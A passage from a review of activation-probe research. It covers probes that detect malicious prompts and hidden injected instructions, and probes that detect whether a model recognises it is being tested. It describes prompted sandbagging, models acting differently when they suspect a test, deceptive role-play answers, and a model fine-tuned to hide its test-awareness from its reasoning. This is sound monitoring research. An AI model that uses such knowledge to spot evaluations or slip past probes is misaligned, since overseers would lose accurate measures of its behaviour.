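The probe caught far fewer plain harmful requests than LlamaGuard, Meta's language model for detecting unsafe content. With the probe's cut-off set to flag 3% of harmless prompts, as LlamaGuard did, the probe caught 64% of the harmful requests and LlamaGuard caught 97%. The probe did better than LlamaGuard on hidden instructions, catching 60% compared with 27%. The comparison isn't equal, because Meta trained LlamaGuard specifically for harmful requests, while the probe wasn't trained on the dataset used to test it.

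### Weights that depend on one dataset

A classifier trained on sparse-autoencoder features identified which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing. One trained on ordinary activations reached 89.1%. As with the classifier that recognised the hospital from an X-ray, this shows that the cue is available, but not whether the probe for malicious prompts uses it.

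Fomin therefore trained a probe on the autoencoder features and measured how much the weight of each feature depends on any one dataset. The retention score of feature $j$ is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight after training on all the datasets and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight when dataset $i$ is left out. The table shows three invented features and three datasets.

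| Feature | Weight, all data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.85 |
| Depends on B | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.06 | 1.9 | 0.03 |
| Reverses without C | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | −0.4 | −0.20 |

The minimum comes from the dataset whose removal lowers the weight most, so a feature scores well only if it keeps its weight whichever dataset is removed. Fomin sets negative values to zero and calls a feature a shortcut if its score is below 0.5.

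By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the limit, rising on Llama from 14% at a limit of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active clearly more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so simply comparing the two classes would not have revealed them as shortcuts. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out.

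A low score doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut. If only one dataset contains instructions hidden in tool outputs, a feature that detects only those instructions would lose its weight when that dataset is left out of training, even though it is relevant to the task. When the training data change, weight can also shift between two features that carry the same information. But a cue that works in every dataset gets a high score even if it is a shortcut. The score is best used to choose features for closer inspection.

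The flagged features also don't seem to cause the drop on unseen datasets by themselves. Removing all 14 from the Llama probe changed its average AUROC on the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin doesn't claim that they explain the gap, and suggests that other features compensate for their removal. The autoencoder has 131,072 features, and many of those outside the top 50 could identify the same datasets, so dataset cues in general may still be responsible for the drop.

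### Why the usual corrections failed

Fomin tried seven standard corrections. The most effective, removing the flagged features on Gemma, raised average accuracy on left-out datasets by only 0.7 points. Giving more weight to small datasets, or equal weight to each category of attack, lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point. Adversarial training against a dataset classifier raised average accuracy by 0.4 points, but its effects on individual datasets varied widely between runs.

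The most informative failure came from deleting the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the dataset. This lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions lowered it by only 0.02. Accuracy changed much more on some datasets, rising by 21.4 points on LLMail, which has instructions hidden in emails, and falling by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, which has them in tool outputs.

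The deleted directions evidently contained information that the probe needed. They held 9.2% of the norm of the probe's weight vector, compared with about 0.4% expected for 16 random directions out of 4,096. Fomin concludes that the directions for dataset identity and for malicious content partly overlap.

Some overlap is expected because eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so any feature that detects harm also helps distinguish AdvBench from Dolly. A classifier trained to identify the dataset will use that information, so deleting its directions also damages the harm probe, much as deleting a gender probe's direction can damage an occupation classifier.

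Reweighting can't balance a dataset like AdvBench, which has no harmless prompts to give more weight. One alternative, which Fomin did not try, is to write harmless counterparts for each malicious dataset. That might not close the whole gap, since accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

### Asking the model to classify the request

David and Fomin kept the same training data but changed what the model was doing when the probe read its activations. They added a short instruction after the user's text and had the probe read the instruction's last token. The main instruction tells the model to start its response by stating whether the input is malicious or benign. The system discards the instruction before the model writes its answer, so the answer doesn't change.

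They tested several versions on three models, using leave-one-dataset-out evaluation with 13 datasets. For each of the nine datasets with malicious prompts, they measured how well the probe ranked those prompts above a shared pool of harmless ones. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in points out of 100, compared with no added text.

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
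|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| "Read the message carefully" (paraphrased) | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify the input as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The labels A and B have no stated meaning, yet on Llama and Gemma they improved the ranking about as much as the real labels did. David and Fomin conclude that asking for a classification matters more than which categories are named. This fits Poulis and colleagues' earlier finding that asking about correctness helped truth probes transfer between tasks. The categories still make some difference, since on Llama asking for a classification by grammar raised the AUROC by 2.0 points, while asking for one by length lowered it by 1.6.

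Real labels also did better than A and B at the strict cut-offs that a deployed monitor needs. When the cut-off flagged only 1% of harmless prompts, naming the real categories increased the share of malicious prompts caught on Llama by an average of 19.6 points, whereas A and B reduced it by 8.4. On Gemma, the real labels increased it by 24.2 points, and A and B by 17.6. These figures are noisy because they depend on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores, but the real labels did better than A and B on all nine datasets in both models.

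One possible explanation is that the instruction makes the model represent malicious prompts from different datasets more similarly. For each dataset, David and Fomin computed the difference-in-means direction between harmless and malicious prompts. On Gemma, these directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.18 without added text and 0.90 with an instruction to classify. With the instruction, a direction computed from the other datasets ranked prompts in the left-out dataset with an AUROC of about 0.93, compared with 0.74 without it.

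That explanation is plausible for Gemma but not for Llama, which gained the most from the instruction even though directions from other datasets already reached 0.93 on it without any added text. Even on Gemma, the unrelated fact improved this kind of transfer about as much as the instruction to classify, so the explanation doesn't show why the instruction helped the trained probe more than the fact did.

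The higher AUROCs also don't show that the probe detects harm. Most of the harmless prompts in the shared pool come from different datasets than the malicious ones, so differences in style can still help the probe rank malicious prompts above harmless ones. David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself. Testing it on harmless rewrites like those of Wang and colleagues would be more informative.

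### Short signals in long texts

A probe can also fail because the new texts are much longer than those it was trained on. Google DeepMind encountered this with probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained the probes on activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them on several kinds of text missing from the training data. The table shows the error rates for three probe designs. An error is a false alarm for harmless texts and a miss for attacks.

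| Test data | Similar data in training? | Linear, averaged | Attention | Rolling attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, short | Yes | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions, short | Yes | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% |
| Harmless security conversations | Yes | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% |
| Harmless, long | No | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Attacks, short | Yes | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Attacks over several turns | Yes | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% |
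| Attacks in long texts | No | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% |

Even when the training data included similar texts, the test data came from a somewhat different source. For example, the researchers used everyday traffic from one Google product for training and from another for testing. They chose each cut-off using separate validation data, which contained only short texts.

The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. With $n$ tokens and activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$, its output before adding a constant is

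$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot h_j.$$

Suppose a probe averages its scores over all tokens and flags a text if the average is above 0. The 50 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each, and every other token scores −1. In a text of 100 tokens, the average is 4.5 and the probe flags it. Above 550 tokens, the average is negative. At 100,000 tokens it is −0.99, almost the same as for a text without the request. The long test texts were built around whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens, which helps explain why the averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks in long texts.

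An attention probe reduces this problem by learning which tokens to weight more heavily. But the weights must still add up to 1, so a token with 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one gets half of the total in a text of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.1% in a text of 900,000.

Taking the highest token score avoids dilution, because adding harmless tokens can't lower the maximum, but it can raise the maximum and cause a false alarm. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the cut-off, and tokens are independent, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. When Kramár and colleagues switched an attention probe to maxima only for testing, it missed none of the attacks in long texts but flagged 44% of the long harmless texts. Training with maxima from the start reduced the false alarms to 7.8%.

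A compromise is to average the probe's scores over short stretches of text and take the highest average. A single odd token then has less influence, but a harmful passage can still stand out. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method for probes on Llama-3.3-70B that detect high-stakes conversations, a broader category than harmful requests.

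According to David and Fomin, the probes caught 43% of high-stakes conversations on shifted data with a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with about 55% for the best monitor that used a separate language model. The probes needed roughly a millionth of the computation. McKenzie and colleagues also combined a probe with a more compute-intensive monitor.

Kramár and colleagues added attention weights to this design and used stretches of ten tokens. Their probe, in the last column of the table, missed only 3% of attacks in long texts and rarely flagged long harmless ones, although they trained it only on shorter texts. They chose it by comparing designs on the test data, so the results may slightly overstate its accuracy, but the improvement over 88% and 99% is far too large for this to explain. Their work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. They also found that passing the least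 certain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

More varied training data can also solve the problem with long texts. When the researchers trained an ordinary attention probe on long texts as well, it missed 1.3% of the attacks in them. But the training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for texts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the accelerators' memory.

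The rolling probe missed 26% of attacks that begin innocently and become harmful over several turns, and the attention probe trained on long texts missed 29%. One likely reason is that the training data included only 41 such attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data to generalise broadly. Their main comparison varies the training data only for long texts, so it doesn't show how many more conversations a probe would need to catch these attacks reliably.

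## Probes for whether a prompt is a test

Developers test a language model before release to predict how it will behave in real use. If the model recognises a test and behaves better than usual, the prediction will be wrong. How much this matters in practice is uncertain. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which doing so had little effect on their answers.

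Asking a model whether it noticed a test is unreliable because the question can suggest the idea. Counting how often the model mentions a test unprompted misses the times it notices one without saying so. The UK AI Security Institute used both methods to compare two versions of Anthropic's model Claude. When asked after each interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A probe could avoid both problems if it detects the model's recognition of a test and not just the typical features of tests.

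### The first probe evidence

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained six linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They preferred the one trained on 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" As in contrast-consistent search, each question appeared once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They used a difference-in-means probe to separate the two answers. The other training sets included simple true statements and a mix of textbook test questions and real user requests.

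Nguyen and colleagues chose each probe's layer by AUROC on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which labels prompts as coming from testing or deployment. The preferred probe scored 0.816. Prompt length alone scored 0.584, the number of special characters 0.598 and a random direction 0.517. They concluded that the probe had learnt meaningful features of evaluation rather than exploiting spurious ones.

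This probe also generalised best to other datasets, which included maths and science benchmarks, contrasted with everyday instructions and real conversations. But its mistakes suggest that it relied on a shortcut. It sometimes classified real requests as tests when they resembled benchmark maths problems, and the prompts it classified as tests were often more structured.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, shows that the baselines were too weak to rule out the possibility that the probe responds to the prompts' format. The SAD test prompts are multiple-choice questions, while the deployment prompts are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.595 for length alone. That classifier was trained on SAD's labels and the probe was not, so their scores don't show which is better. But any direction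 that responds to the multiple-choice format could do well on this dataset, so the probe's score of 0.816 is weak evidence that it detects whether the model recognises a test.

### Crossing context with format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the context of a prompt (test or real use) from its format (benchmark or free-form). This gives four sets of prompts:

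- tests in benchmark format, from the question sets MMLU, ARC and GSM8K
- real requests in free form, from the first messages of ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations
- real requests in benchmark format, which the language model DeepSeek-V3 made by rewriting ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or short word problems
- tests in free form, from the first lines of dialogues in MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about conversations

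The standard probe was trained only on the first two sets, where context and format always coincide, and a second probe was trained on all four. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests, using activations from layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Other layers gave similar results.

| Probe | Tests, benchmark format | Tests, free-form | Real requests, free-form | Real requests, benchmark format |
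|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Trained on all four sets | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The median benchmark question was 248 characters long and the median ShareGPT message was 113, so Devbunova matched the two sets by length before training. She divided the benchmark questions into 30 ranges of length and drew the same number of messages from each range, which left 1,076 prompts in each set. Length therefore can't explain how the standard probe separated its training data. She didn't match the other two sets. The MuTual lines were shorter and the rewritten requests slightly longer, so the second probe could have used length.

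Format affected the standard probe's classifications far more than tone did. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the ShareGPT messages in a formal, impersonal style but left them in free form, the probe classified almost none of them as tests. When the rewrites had both a formal tone and a benchmark format, it classified 88 to 91% as tests.

### What the second probe may have learnt

Putting the requests into benchmark format raised the share that the standard probe classified as tests from 0% to 94.5%, so the probe clearly relied on format. It is less clear whether this counts as a mistake. The label "real request" describes where the content came from, but few users write four answer options for their own question, so a model that saw such a prompt would have good reason to suspect a test.

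The free-form tests have the opposite problem, because they may contain no sign of a test. A MuTual item asks for a suitable reply to a conversation, and Devbunova approximated a free-form test by keeping only the conversation's first line. The standard probe's 0% on these prompts therefore doesn't show that the probe missed a test the model had recognised.

This also makes the second probe's 100% hard to interpret. Devbunova concludes that the probe learnt the underlying concept of context, but she tested it on held-out prompts from the same four sources, so it may have learnt to recognise MuTual dialogues and DeepSeek's rewrites. A linear probe could easily do this, because if the average activations of the four sources don't all lie in one plane, a flat boundary can divide them into any two groups, whether or not the groups have anything in common. This explanation is an inference from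 the design of her experiments, and their results neither confirm it nor rule it out.

One check would be to train a probe on a meaningless grouping, with benchmark questions and ShareGPT messages in one class and MuTual lines and rewritten requests in the other. If that probe also scored close to 100%, the second probe's accuracy would be weak evidence that it detects context.

The decisive test would hold out a whole dataset from training, as in the leave-one-dataset-out tests of probes for harmful requests. The most useful dataset to hold out would combine new conversational test prompts that contain some sign of being a test, such as an implausible scenario, with real messages of similar length and style. Only a probe that had learnt context, rather than how to recognise MuTual, should separate the test prompts from the real messages.

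Devbunova tested both probes on 920 prompts from two outside sources, AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither probe classified any of them as tests. Researchers wrote these prompts for evaluations, so they count as tests under the 2×2 design's labelling rule. The second probe's failure on all of them favours the explanation that it recognised sources. But many of the prompts look like something a malicious user might write, so the model may not have recognised them as tests.

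The result seems to contradict Nguyen and colleagues, whose probe classified most safety tests as tests. The share was 100% for the insider-trading scenario, 94.2% for sandbagging, 80.6% for role-play and 37.0% for a set of shorter scenarios in which a model has a reason to lie. The two studies used different models and training data, and Nguyen and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over all tokens while Devbunova used only the last one. Format may also explain part of the disagreement, because many of the deception tests are long scenarios or multiple-choice questions, whereas AdvBench and HarmBench consist mostly of plain requests.

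### Pairs that differ only in framing

Another way to remove the format shortcut is to train on prompts that have the same format. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this with 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. Both prompts in a pair contain the same task, but one tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The probe direction is the average difference between their activations,

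$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a(x_i^{\text{real}}) - a(x_i^{\text{test}})\right),$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation at the last token of prompt $x$. Suppose each activation is the sum of a part for the task and a part for the framing. The task's part is the same in both prompts and cancels, along with its format and length. In Devbunova's standard training data, by contrast, the format differs between the two classes and stays in the direction.

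Heidari and colleagues tested the probe on six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, using four datasets that were not used to build it. They set the cut-off on WildChat, which contains real conversations, and two benchmarks, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. They then measured how well the probe separated new WildChat prompts from prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark. The probe's AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, while random directions scored near 0.5.

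The results varied considerably between layers, and some AUROCs for the Olmo models fell below 0.5. When the researchers averaged the scores over all tokens in Nemotron3-49B, the middle and late layers had an AUROC of about 0.3 on MASK, so the orientation that had worked for the other two benchmarks was reversed there.

Detecting format doesn't help the probe in training, because the training pairs are matched. But MASK and WildChat still differ in topic, style and length, so a direction that happens to overlap with one of these could separate the two datasets. Heidari and colleagues consider this unlikely because of how they built the probe. Matching the test data as well would give stronger evidence.

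The wording of the framing is another possible cue in these pairs. To measure its effect, Noël combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of announcing real use, and put each combination around identical tasks. Directions from the same framing but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different framings averaged only 0.37. The pairing therefore removes the effect of the task very well, but the resulting direction depends heavily on how the framing is worded.

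The choice of framing can change a study's conclusion. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, probe scores rose with model size under 21 of the 36 framings and fell under the other 15. Noël estimates that even under generous assumptions, a reliable comparison between models needs about nine framings. The four models are a small sample, but scores also trended in both directions in two other model families.

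Noël's other check keeps the training pairs but randomly chooses which prompt in each pair is labelled as the test, so the resulting direction has no consistent connection with being tested. He applied this to 204 question pairs released by Archit Manek and measured how far the AUROC at the best layer was above or below 0.5. The scrambled directions reached 70 to 116% of the published values. Choosing the best of many layers can make even a meaningless direction look informative, so the 16 framing pairs would need the same check before an AUROC just above 0.7 could count as strong evidence.

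### Steering as a test of what a probe reads

A probe can separate two datasets with information that the model never uses. Researchers can test for this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the probe direction to the model's activations while it runs. If the output changes as expected, the model's later computation responds to that direction, which the probe's accuracy alone can't show.

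Heidari and colleagues steered four models on 1,000 MASK prompts. A judge model rated each output from 0 to 3 for how clearly it showed awareness of being tested. Pushing the activations towards the "test" side raised the average rating by up to about 1.5 for Qwen3-8B, 0.7 for Olmo3-7B and 0.2 for Olmo3-32B. The effect on Qwen3-32B was irregular, and some settings produced empty answers.

So the direction can influence what these models write about being tested, but the experiment did not measure whether they became more honest or more cautious. The direction came from prompts that mention an evaluator, so adding it may simply make the models more likely to bring up evaluation. The researchers compared the probe's classifications with those of random directions, but they report no such comparison for steering. That control would be valuable because the largest vectors added were as long as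 an average activation.

Nguyen and colleagues found that steering with the probe direction had almost no effect on a different behaviour, deliberate underperformance. They told Llama that it would be shut down if it seemed too competent and should get as many answers wrong as possible, which lowered its accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while telling the model that it was deployed and need not worry about being shut down recovered 83%. The researchers suggest that the model did not use this representation to underperform. That is plausible, since the prompt had told it directly to give wrong answers. Steering could still affect behaviour that depends on the model recognising a test for itself.

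*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) changed the prompts instead of the activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven versions of each of 371 role-play prompts, and the study used the version that Nguyen and colleagues' probe scored as most like real use. Deceptive answers fell by an average of 25 percentage points across six models. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to evaluation awareness, but the rewriting could also change the task. One original prompt told the model to play an employee spreading rumours about a colleague. In the rewritten version, a user asked for advice on what to say. A model might refuse to give that advice, or answer more honestly, for reasons unrelated to evaluation awareness. A better test would compare the highest-scoring rewrite with an equally natural one that the probe scored low.

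Donnelly and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. This let them compare steering and prediction directly. They used the direction from the same 16 framing pairs both to steer the model and to predict the symbol before it appeared. The table shows how often the symbol appeared and the AUROC for predicting it without steering.

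| Prompts | No steering | Steered towards "test" | Steered towards "real use" | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% | 0.48 |
| EvalAwareBench | 11.7% | 56.4% | 0.2% | 0.49 |
| Triggers | 4.8% | 45.7% | 0.0% | 0.44 |
| BBH | 63.2% | 62.6% | 37.9% | 0.93 |

EvalAwareBench and Triggers are sets of prompts for studying evaluation awareness, and BBH is a reasoning benchmark. On all but BBH, the direction strongly affected the symbol both ways but predicted it no better than chance. The high AUROC on BBH probably reflects a shortcut, because BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

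A direction can control a behaviour without predicting it. Suppose one coordinate of the activations is 1 when the model recognises a test and −1 when it doesn't, and only this coordinate determines the symbol. A second, unrelated coordinate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 10. A probe with weights $(1, 1)$ adds the two, so its scores mostly reflect the second coordinate and its AUROC is only about 0.56. Yet adding $(2, 2)$ to the activations moves the first coordinate from −1 to 1 and produces the symbol every time. A successful steering experiment therefore doesn't show that the probe's scores follow the property on ordinary prompts.

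The comparison between steering and prediction isn't exact, because the researchers steered at six layers but read the probe at one. They also built the direction using the original model, and fine-tuning may have changed how the model represents tests. Probes trained on reasoning that mentioned tests did somewhat better. The best of them had a median AUROC of 0.66, but it was also close to chance on EvalAwareBench and Triggers.

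The symbol itself largely tracked the prompt's format. It appeared on 99.7% of MMLU's multiple-choice questions but 5.0% of HarmBench's requests. If the model relies on format to recognise tests, a probe that responds to format may be detecting part of what the model uses. But the symbol's frequency can also change while the format stays the same. The symbol appeared on 0.1% of the same MMLU questions when the system prompt stated that the interaction was not an evaluation, and on 99.9% when the system prompt stated that it was. A probe for recognition should give very different scores in these two conditions, while a probe for multiple-choice format should give nearly the same score in both.
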